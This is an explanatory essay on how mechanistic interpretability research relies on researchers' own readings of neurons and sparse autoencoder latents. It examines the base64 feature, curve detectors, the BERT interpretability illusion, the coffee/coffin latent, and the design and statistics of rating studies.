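# Researcher judgment as ground truth in interpretability research

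## How an interpretability finding comes to rest on a researcher's reading

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Developers design the training process but not the mechanism it produces, so nobody knows at the outset how a finished network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of finding out into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. The description usually comes from a person who looks at examples or a diagram and decides what they mean, and often nobody has checked it any other way. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers commonly treat a hypothesis about a component as a conclusion. When they do, the researcher's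 reading becomes the ground truth, the answer that people assume is correct and check results against.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into lists of numbers, and transforms those lists layer by layer to produce a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the number that one unit of the network produces on a given input. For example, a unit might produce 0 on the word "table" and 6 on a line of Arabic. Neurons, the single positions in those lists, are the obvious units to study, but they are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a very small language model with one layer of 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

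Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the activations, or weighted combinations of many neurons, that they take to stand for one concept each, such as Arabic script. A network could hold more features than it has neurons if every feature has its own combination and only a few are active at once. The common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE approximates the 512 activations on a token, x, as

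x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

where each d is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that latent is active on this token, and b is a constant. Training on 8 billion samples pushed down the error of the approximation and, at the same time, the sum of the f values, so that nearly all of them are zero on any one token.

A researcher, rather than this procedure, gives a latent its meaning, normally starting from the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the latent is most active. If the twenty strongest are all passages in Arabic script, the researcher writes "Arabic script" as the label, a short description used for the latent from then on.

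A circuit is a set of components that carry out one task together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for questions that mention a city and ask for the capital of its state. They found a small group of neurons that handles the step from city to state. They also found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, so researchers still disagree about which unit to interpret.

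In a causal test, a researcher changes or removes an internal component of a model and measures the effect on the output. Suppose a model is completing "the capital of France is", and the researcher copies in activations recorded on the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations carry information that differs between the two sentences. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the test cannot detect information the sentences share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

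### Why there is no answer key

An engineer can test an image classifier against photographs already labelled as showing cats, but an interpretability researcher has no such label for what latent 2,357 means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any computation and can alter any number in it, yet still do not understand the system. They have no list of the concepts involved. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* when they write that interpretability "lacks true concept labels".

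The standard terms for the resulting problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it.

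An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

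That argument seems right about looking and less decisive about testing. A person who cannot see whether an account is faithful can still design an experiment that would embarrass a false one. For circuits, the usual experiment yields a number. Arora and colleagues use

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m measures, say, how much the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". For m(circuit) they hold every unit outside the circuit at its average value, and for m(nothing) they hold all units there. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the preference, and about 200 neurons come close to that on their grammar benchmark. But the formula contains no labels. A researcher could give all 200 neurons the wrong names and the score would stay the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this behavioural faithfulness, a match of outputs,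 and they ask for something harder, an explanation whose intermediate steps match the network's own.

Other measures rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because conclusions about it can vary with the task and the model. Someone therefore still has to choose the measure and decide what score is good enough. Jacovi and Goldberg accept a version of this, since they expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree rather than yes or no.

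### The base64 feature, decision by decision

One of the best-documented features in the literature shows where researchers make these choices. Bricken and colleagues reported that latent A/1/2357 in their small model responds to base64 text. Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as an image, as plain text in 64 characters: the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, + and /.

Bricken and colleagues made choices that shaped which features they would study before they read any examples. The first was to use an SAE, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe commits the researcher to the theory that concepts are directions and that few are active at once. Another was the SAE's size. They found one base64 feature with 512 latents, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. They chose the 4,096-latent run for close study and acknowledge that the question of a correct number may have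 no answer. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none that satisfied them, so they used several signals. The first on their list was whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection.

The researchers had reason to expect this feature. They had earlier found a base64 neuron in a differently built model, and base64 features turned up so regularly that the team came to use their presence as a "debugging heuristic" for SAE runs. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the feature's appearance in the published run weaker evidence than if it had been a surprise. How much weaker depends on how many runs the team adjusted or dropped because no base64 feature appeared.

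The researchers then chose examples by sampling text at random from every level of activation, instead of showing only the strongest cases, because units that look coherent at their highest activations often respond to a mixture of things at lower ones. The display shows four tokens on either side of the active one.

Calling A/1/2357 the "base64 feature" was a further decision, because the name fits all three base64 latents in this run and the paper supports a narrower one. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters within base64 strings, and a second latent fires mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule at first. Then the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and guessed that it picks out base64 that encodes ordinary text. This guess came from their reading of the examples, but a computer could check it. When they decoded the top examples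 for all three latents, only those for the third contained readable text.

What to count as an exception is the decision on which most depends. To check the label without relying on their eyes, Bricken and colleagues computed a score for each string s:

log( P(s | base64) / P(s) )

The top term is the probability of s as random base64, where each permitted character has probability 1/64 and any other character almost none. The bottom term is the product of each token's frequency in the data as a whole. A five-letter English word that makes up one token in 100,000 has a probability of (1/64)⁵ as random base64, or roughly one in a billion, so the ratio is far below 1 and the score is negative, as it should be. If "3F9A" splits into four tokens, each with a frequency of one in 1,000, its probability is about 6 in 100 million as random base64 and one in a trillion in the general data, so the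 score is strongly positive. But "3F9A" could just as well be hexadecimal, which uses only the digits and the letters A to F.

The correlation between this score and the activity of A/1/2357 was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement; a straight-line fit would account for about 14 percent of the variation. The correlations for the paper's other showcase features were 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.8 for DNA sequences and 0.55 for Hebrew. A low correlation could mean that the label is wrong, that the latent covers only part of the concept, or that the score is a poor measure of base64. The authors mainly favored the last explanation, writing that "the proxy is too broad". They explain that hexadecimal strings trigger the proxy, while the model has a separate feature for those strings, A/1/3817.

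The explanation is a good one, and the arithmetic above shows why it could be true, but it is unclear how much of the shortfall it explains. The authors believe it accounts for most of it, but they don't report the correlation with hexadecimal strings removed, although they mention having built a similar score for hexadecimal. The digits that activate a sister latent instead must also account for some of the shortfall. The authors examined DNA more thoroughly. They presented cases where the score and the feature disagreed, and found that in all but two the feature had picked out real DNA that the score missed, for example because of a space between letters.

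In the base64 case, a computed measure and a human reading disagreed, and the researchers went with the reading. This preference was deliberate. When Bricken and colleagues turn from their showcase to the typical feature, they write that "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment of interpretability", and they give this as their reason for having an annotator score a sample without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. Taken literally, the statement is hard to fault, since asking a person is a fair way to find out whether people can make sense of a feature. The problem arises when researchers also use the same judgment as a measure of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against.

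The last decision was to report this feature. The authors describe their showcase as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", since a score like the one above is easy to write for an alphabet and very hard to write for, say, text about fantasy games. They had other evidence for base64 besides the correlation:

- The output tokens that the latent makes more likely include a distinct group typical of base64. The SAE never saw these effects during training, so they are a real check on the reading.
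- Removing the latent's contribution lowers the probability of the appropriate tokens, and forcing it to a high value produces matching behaviour.
- A second model, trained from a different random start, has a latent whose activity correlates with this one at 0.85.
- The most similar single neuron correlates at only 0.18 and also fires on code, HTML and parts of web addresses, so the SAE did not merely rediscover a neuron.

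The base64 reading rests on much more than a glance at some examples, and it is very probably right in outline. A reader still has to take some things on trust, including that hexadecimal strings explain most of the low correlation and that the rejected training runs would not have changed the conclusion. The choice of examples needs less trust, because all the features are in a public browser that anyone can sort at random.

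### What the judgment is a judgment of

The statement "This is a base64 feature" can answer at least four questions, and evidence for one answer often gives little support to the next.

Examples drawn from across the activation range can show whether there is a pattern, and here they show one. They establish only an association, meaning that the unit tends to be active when a certain kind of text is present.

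Causal tests are weaker than they look for checking whether a name is right. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that setting neurons to zero shows which ones a model relies on, but not whether their labels are accurate. To test a label, it constructs new inputs from the proposed concept and checks whether the neuron responds. The right name is the least settled question about A/1/2357, since "base64", "letters in base64" and perhaps narrower names all fit much of the evidence.

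Being able to read a property off a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Some other concept in an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. The prediction would then succeed, but altering those activations might have no effect on the refusal. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) concludes that work which stops at the explanation produces "candidates rather than findings". Ayonrinde and Jaburi require three tests: the property can be read off the activations, removing that information hurts performance, and inserting it makes the model err as if the property were present. The removal and forcing experiments are good evidence that the network uses the base64 feature.

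The account may not hold for other data or other models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that explanations checked only on the kind of data that produced them can create an illusion of understanding, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a circuit may work on one slice of a benchmark and fail on the rest. The twin latent is some evidence that the account holds more widely, but its model had the same design and training data, so a slightly wrong name would fit both latents equally well. The earlier base64 neuron is stronger evidence because it comes from a different architecture and somewhat different data. Bricken and colleagues note that a feature in a one-layer model affects the output almost linearly, which makes its effects easy to read but may make the results less likely to carry over to models with many layers.

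## When inspection deserves trust, and how it misleads

Bricken and colleagues trusted their own reading of the base64 latent over a computed score, and they were probably right to. People who spend years looking inside networks get good at parts of it, but it is hard to know which parts.

### The best case for looking

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give the fullest defence of inspection in *Zoom In*, an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1. They had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and knew that some people found such work too qualitative to be science. They replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and that Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope changed biology.

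The comparison also gives reason for caution. The same essay lists three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and one of them was badly wrong. He claimed that cells form freely, the way crystals do. People could see cells through microscopes well before anyone correctly explained where cells come from.

Olah and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that small claims about networks are falsifiable. Claims about a whole network are hard to make both precise and true. But someone who understands a circuit of a dozen neurons should be able to predict what will change if they edit one of its weights, then make the edit and check. If the circuit is small enough, they can work out the prediction mathematically. However, such a claim covers very little of what the network does. Olah and colleagues also concede that the field has no shared standard for judging the quality of interpretability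 work.

Their worked example is a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. They offer seven arguments:

- Computer-generated images that excite one of these neurons as much as possible contain curves.
- Photographs that excite it strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter or tilted ones.
- It responds to drawn curves, and does not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
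- As a researcher rotates an image, one neuron gradually stops responding and the next in the family starts.
- The weights leading into the neuron amount to a readable procedure for finding curves.
- Later neurons that take input from it detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
- When the researchers set weights by hand to carry out that procedure, the result behaved much like the original neurons.

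Each argument makes up for a weakness in another. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) noticed that many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons, 3b:379, show clocks. The photographs alone would make "clock detector" a reasonable label, but simple drawn arcs with no clock in them raise the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The hand-set weights are perhaps the evidence least open to wishful thinking, because someone who had misread the mechanism would be unlikely to write weights that reproduce it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) covers that mechanism separately.

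Nick Cammarata also tested whether his visual judgment matched the activity of neuron 3b:379. He sorted more than 800 images, drawn from every level of activation, into four groups (curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and curve facing the wrong way) without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. His groups matched its activity well. The test was blind, but he was the only rater and he knew the hypothesis.

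However, many images that Cammarata had put in neither curve group still excited the neuron in this test. The team then generated pictures of what had driven the neuron in those images and saw faint curves that he had missed. He had begun to see afterimages after hours of staring at curves, and the team concluded that in these cases the neuron may be better at finding curves than a person. The team may well be right, but these pictures show whatever excites the earlier neurons that feed 3b:379. Many of those are themselves curve and line detectors, so the method might show curves in almost any image. Just as the researchers in the base64 case kept their reading when a score conflicted with it, the team kept its hypothesis when blind labels conflicted with it, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute than the falsifiability argument suggests it should be.

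The evidence that neuron 3b:379 detects curves is strong. Olah and colleagues leave open only the possibility that something else also activates it, rarely or weakly. Gathering this evidence took months, though the team had expected to need a week. They nonetheless write that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that a generated image and a page of photographs, which take seconds to view, are together strong evidence of what a neuron does. The curve neurons alone don't justify that general conclusion. The team knows its first glance was right because months of checking confirmed it, and one confirmed case gives little idea of how often unchecked first glances are right.

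### What reliable intuition needs

Psychologists have also asked when expert judgment deserves trust. Klein admired experts such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent his career showing that confident judgments are often wrong. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but found that they mostly agreed.

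They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. Intuition can be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. Some neonatal intensive care nurses could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. They had seen many sick infants, and each case soon showed whether they had been right. Stock traders get plenty of practice but probably have no valid cues to learn from, because the price would already reflect any useful public information.

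Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions because it depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is. Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence "both redundant and flimsy" produces too much confidence. A page of top-activating examples is likely to produce this overconfidence. The examples resemble each other because one procedure picked them all for the same property, so the twentieth adds little to the first three, even though a reader may feel they have seen twenty pieces of evidence.

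Interpretability meets the regularity condition in one sense, since a fixed network always gives the same activation for the same input. It is less clear whether the cues are valid, meaning whether the appearance of a unit's strongest examples indicates what the unit does in general. This could differ between networks.

Lack of feedback is the bigger problem. A researcher who thinks a neuron detects curves can draw one and see within seconds whether the neuron responds. Someone who labels latents in a language model often records a label and moves on to the next latent without any feedback. Thousands of hours of this may build confidence without skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he still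 felt confident in them.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients and seemed to confirm his hunches. A milder version of this problem occurs when a team adjusts a sparse autoencoder until its latents look meaningful and then reports as a finding that they look meaningful. Using base64 features as a debugging aid has a little of the same problem.

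Expertise also varies between tasks in the same field. Auditors can be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a researcher who interprets curve neurons well may have no special skill with a latent that supposedly represents flattery.

### How a reading goes wrong

Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for cases that fit, can mislead even an honest researcher. Someone who believes that a latent stands for coffee will naturally test it on sentences about coffee. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines a latent from Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, that was labeled "references to coffee". The latent also responds to "coffin", apparently because it detects the letters "coff". Every English sentence containing the word "coffee" fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires a different kind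 of test, such as a sentence about a coffin. Researchers can guard against this bias by thinking of a rival label that explains the same examples, then finding an input that fits only one of the labels.

Cherry-picking, the choice of favourable examples, is easy when there are many examples to choose from. The SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used have 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, or just over a million in total. If only one latent in a thousand behaved well, a researcher would still have about a thousand good examples to show. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that the field's narrow scope may lead to cherry-picked achievements.

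Readers can't easily detect cherry-picking from outside. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that describe how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. It finds that cherry-picked explanations can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even when the explainer is quite open about the procedure. A reader who repeats the stated procedure and gets the same explanation still doesn't know what else the explainer saw and left out. The paper therefore recommends setting constraints in advance on how people produce and report explanations. A gallery of features is a different kind of explanation, but the problem of unseen alternatives applies equally to it.

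Looking only at top activations hides most of what a unit does. One of the Llama latents has a label about climate change and is active on 96.67 percent of tokens. A page of its strongest examples might well be about climate change, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the latent is almost always on. To avoid this problem, Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activations, as did *Curve Detectors*.

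The opposite mistake is to blame the tool whenever a unit looks meaningless. Suppose half the latents in a newly trained SAE make no sense. The researcher suspects a bug, poor training settings or a weak method, and keeps adjusting until more of them make sense. Any of those suspicions may be correct, but a researcher who always blames the tool can never learn that some of what the network represents is hard to read.

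There is a mathematical reason to expect such cases. In a one-layer language model, a latent with activation f raises or lowers the score of each possible next token by an amount roughly proportional to f. For any two tokens A and B, this gives

P(A) / P(B) = r × e^(kf)

where r is the ratio when the latent is off and k is a constant for that pair. As f grows, the ratio can only rise or only fall. Now take weather reports whose writers call mild days "pleasant" and call both cold and hot days "unpleasant". As the temperature climbs, the ratio of "pleasant" to "unpleasant" should rise and then fall. No single latent that simply increases with temperature can produce that. The network would need some other arrangement, such as two latents that work together, and a person who looked at one of them alone would see a fragment. The SAE could be working perfectly.

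### The appeal of pictures

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made the general case against unchecked readings. They call intuition an indispensable first step, but argue that interpretability researchers too often stop there. Their first example is the bell curve, which most people picture as a hump with most of its mass near the middle. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all its mass lies in a thin shell some distance from the centre. Networks have many dimensions, so intuitions formed on simple pictures may fail inside them.

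A striking image gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own preoccupations in an inkblot. They add that it creates researcher degrees of freedom, which are defensible choices a researcher can keep changing, knowingly or not, until a result looks good. They advise being most sceptical of the images that feel most intuitive.

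Much of their evidence comes from saliency maps, heatmaps that are supposed to show which parts of an image led a network to its answer. A map for a photograph of a cat might highlight the ears. One experiment they describe found that many of these methods produced nearly the same map after the network's parameters had been reset, and that the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Edges stand out to people, so the maps looked sensible regardless of what the network was doing. In another study, people who saw such maps became no better at predicting a network's answers, though a later study found a weak improvement.

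They are also doubtful about single neurons. One well-known study found a neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a product review was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos also trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond to some categories much more than others. The networks largely worked without such neurons, and some performed better. This result isn't direct evidence about the curve neurons, because curves appear in many categories of photograph and a curve detector need not favour any of them.

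Instead, they want a hypothesis that could fail. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to test. A better hypothesis predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that removing the most selective of them will reduce it more. It is better still to include a rival hypothesis, such as that the network stores "curve" as a combination of many neurons, in which case removing that combination should do more damage than removing the single neurons.

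Leavitt and Morcos say that Olah and colleagues, among others, base claims solely on visualization or other qualitative properties. That seems harsh, since Olah and colleagues also set weights by hand and proposed testing circuits by editing them. The two teams mostly agree on what good evidence would look like, but disagree about whether single neurons are a promising place to look for it.

### An illusion, measured

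In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) ran an informative test of inspection almost by accident. They were looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They picked one of these numbers, treated it as a neuron, and read the sentences that made it largest.

Neuron 221's top sentences, the ones that activated it most, suggested a clear label in each of three datasets, but the three labels were unrelated. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. When the team ran the same model on Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date, and several were about historical events. The top sentences from novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases.

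To find out how common this was, the team assembled sets of ten from 624,712 sentences in four datasets. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated one of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Others were the top ten for one of 33 random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers that nobody had reason to think meaningful. The remaining 29 sets were drawn at random. Two annotators looked for any property the sentences in each set shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

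| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

A likelihood ratio shows how much such an observation is worth. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Suppose that both annotators find a pattern in a set. If the question is whether the set came from a neuron or from a random draw of sentences, the ratio is

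0.80 / 0.14 ≈ 5.7

Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give odds of 5.7 to 1 for the neuron, or about 85 percent. If the question is whether the set came from a neuron or from a random direction, the ratio is

0.80 / 0.82 ≈ 1

and the same person should stay at about 50 percent.

A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is strong evidence that something other than chance brought them together, because random sentences seldom produce a pattern. But researchers usually want to know whether the neuron is a special unit of meaning, and the pattern is no evidence of that, because random directions produce patterns just as often as neurons do. A study that compared its neurons only with random text would have missed this and reported a clear success.

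These figures are rough. The 14 percent rests on four sets, so the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 3 or well above 10. The ratio also depends on requiring two annotators to agree. The table implies that one annotator from each pair, working alone, would have found patterns in about 84 percent of the neuron sets and 33 percent of the random ones, a ratio of only 2.6. Annotators also differed a great deal. A set can contain more than one pattern, and one annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets while another found 40 in 25 sets.

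Changing the dataset undermines the labels, because each neuron produced on average about 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The random directions don't prove that BERT's neurons are meaningless. Neuron 221 may really have several meanings, and Quora may contain few sentences about the Battle of Britain. Even so, a researcher who had seen only the Quora list would have confidently given the neuron a wrong label.

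Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Sets in which annotators saw a pattern were more clustered than sets in which they saw none. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the far end of a direction holds different neighbours in each. Unusual sentences add to the illusion. In the Quora data, the most isolated 1 percent of sentences filled 48 percent of the places in the top-ten lists, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the team left such sentences out.

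They also found directions with a more stable meaning. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. By chance, this would happen for 1.7 percent of word-neuron pairs. Within a single dataset, it happened for 23 to 30 percent. In all four datasets at once, it happened for 1.9 percent, which is small but far above what chance would give for all four together. So some of BERT's directions do carry meaning across datasets, but looking at the ten top sentences is a poor way to find them.

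### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge and colleagues studied SAE latents, which are in some ways a harder target than BERT's neurons. They tried to reproduce, on Llama 3.1, an Anthropic study that had found interpretable features in a much larger model, and at first they succeeded. Latent 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it and asked the model to complete "My favorite drink is", the answer changed from a margarita to coffee.

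Ronge and colleagues also examined the latent's neighbours, though their results up to that point could have looked convincing on their own. Another latent in the same layer supposedly represents drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but it responds to "cup of poison" and not to the word "coffee" by itself. A latent with a label about Morocco also responds to "morsel" and "morals". One whose label mentions exposure to hazards responds just as readily to the exposure of a photograph.

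Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels can distinguish similar latents. Layer 18 has five latents with coffee in their descriptions, so they wrote ten words or phrases matching each description and measured how all five latents responded to each list. If the labels were accurate, each latent should have responded most strongly, relative to the others, to its own list. That happened for two of the five lists, and one would be expected by chance. They conclude that the descriptions can't separate these latents, and with so few words the result could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

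Some of this is due to the labels rather than the latents. A language model wrote the labels from samples of text, and a careful person might have done better. For example, when the researchers suppressed the coffin latent and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". That is what should happen if the latent stands for the letters "coff", so the latent is quite easy to understand once someone has the right hypothesis. Inspecting the coffee examples gave the wrong idea, and trying a different word corrected it.

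Ronge and colleagues admit that they, too, relied on chosen examples because they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They reasonably argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who hopes to use these methods where safety is at stake. But chosen examples can't show how common either failures or successes are.

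## Rating studies, with and without blinding

To find out how common readable units are, researchers have to draw units at random and ask people to judge them. A rating study does this and combines the judgments into one number, such as the share of latents that people call interpretable. Researchers can also blind the raters by hiding facts that could sway them, such as which method produced an item. The BERT illusion study already used blinding in 2021.

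Four studies from 2023 and 2024 show how much the designs differ. Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared SAE latents with neurons. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) studied latents from attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) compared the new Gated SAE with the standard design. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) also compared latents with neurons, and included the units that mattered most for two tasks. These studies can't show whether practice has changed since 2024.

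| Study | Raters | Items | Answer | Hidden from raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One author | 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons | 0 to 14 points | Whether the unit was a latent or a neuron |
| Kissane and colleagues | Two authors | 30 latents per SAE | Interpretable or not | No blinding described |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Five experts for one model, seven for another | 150 and 192 latents | Yes, maybe or no | SAE design, layer and, with one exception, part of the layer |
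| Marks and colleagues | Machine learning researchers, number not given | Random units, plus the top 30 for each task | 0 to 100 | No blinding described |

### From a sample to a score

The researcher decides which units can enter the sample before anyone rates them. Kissane and colleagues sampled at random but left out dead latents, which never activated in 100,000 inputs. This is reasonable, since a dead latent gives a rater nothing to read, but the percentage rated interpretable then covers only live latents. If a fifth of an SAE's latents were dead, "80 percent interpretable" would mean 64 percent of all its latents.

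The researcher also chooses what the raters see. Kissane and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for each latent, random examples from lower activation levels, and the output tokens that the latent makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled equally from each. The annotator formed one hypothesis about the unit and then scored each interval against it, so a unit could score well at the top of its range and badly lower down. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked specifically whether an explanation fitted the highest-activating examples, where the BERT study found convincing patterns even for random directions.

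A rubric tells raters how to turn an impression into an answer. Kissane and colleagues set a high bar for "interpretable", such as a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones. The most detailed rubric is the one in Bricken and colleagues' study. The annotator first forms an interpretation from the unit's activations and from the output tokens it promotes, then gives:

- 0 to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation
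- 0 to 5 points for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it
- 0 to 3 points for how well the promoted output tokens fit it
- 1 point if some promoted tokens don't fit but the size of the effect separates them from those that do
- 0 to 3 points for how specific the interpretation is

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits and so cannot earn the one point that requires them. An interval could reach 12 with scores of 3, 4, 3, 0 and 2. More than a fifth of the available points are for the annotator's confidence, which Kahneman and Klein found to be a poor guide to accuracy.

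The median interval from a latent scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable, a threshold they call very subjective, but the gap between the medians is so wide that the exact threshold hardly matters. The figure of 412 intervals overstates the amount of evidence, because there are only about two and a half intervals per unit, and one good or bad hypothesis affects every interval from the same unit.

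The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was an author of the paper and had written the rubric with a colleague. Marks and colleagues went outside their own team and recruited machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety from a Slack channel. They call these raters "crowdworkers", though the term suggests members of the public doing piecework. They acknowledge that recruiting from this group affected the results and expect a random sample of people would have varied more.

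The raters also tended to describe a unit by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammar, such as "plural nouns". Adding more raters with the same habit would make the average steadier but no more accurate.

Finally, the researcher pools the answers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had each rater judge latents from both SAE designs at the same place in the same model, then compared that rater's answers for the two designs, which cancels out differences between strict and lenient raters. They counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, and found an average advantage of 0.13 for the Gated SAE, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. They concluded that the Gated SAE's latents are at least comparable, but could not say that the latents are better. That seems right, since the interval starts at 0 and the Gated SAE is therefore unlikely to be worse.

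Some of the same researchers soon reused the procedure to compare three SAE designs. Five raters scored 405 latents, this time seeing examples from the whole range of activation. They rated the designs about equally.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. In the study by Marks and colleagues, random latents averaged 52.8 out of 100 and random neurons 32.6, but there is no way to convert 52.8 to a score of 12 on one scale or a "maybe" on another. Comparing scores within the study is more useful. The latents that mattered most to a classifier of biographies averaged 81.5, while the equivalent neurons averaged 36.0.

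### What thirty latents can show

Kissane and colleagues judged 24 of 30 latents interpretable in one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. That is 80 percent, but another 30 latents from the same layer would probably have given a different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of latents, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, this comes to

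(0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128

or roughly 63 to 90 percent. Kissane and colleagues used a more conservative method and reported 61.4 to 92.3 percent. On either calculation, the same result is compatible with more than a third of the layer's latents making no sense to the raters, or with fewer than a tenth.

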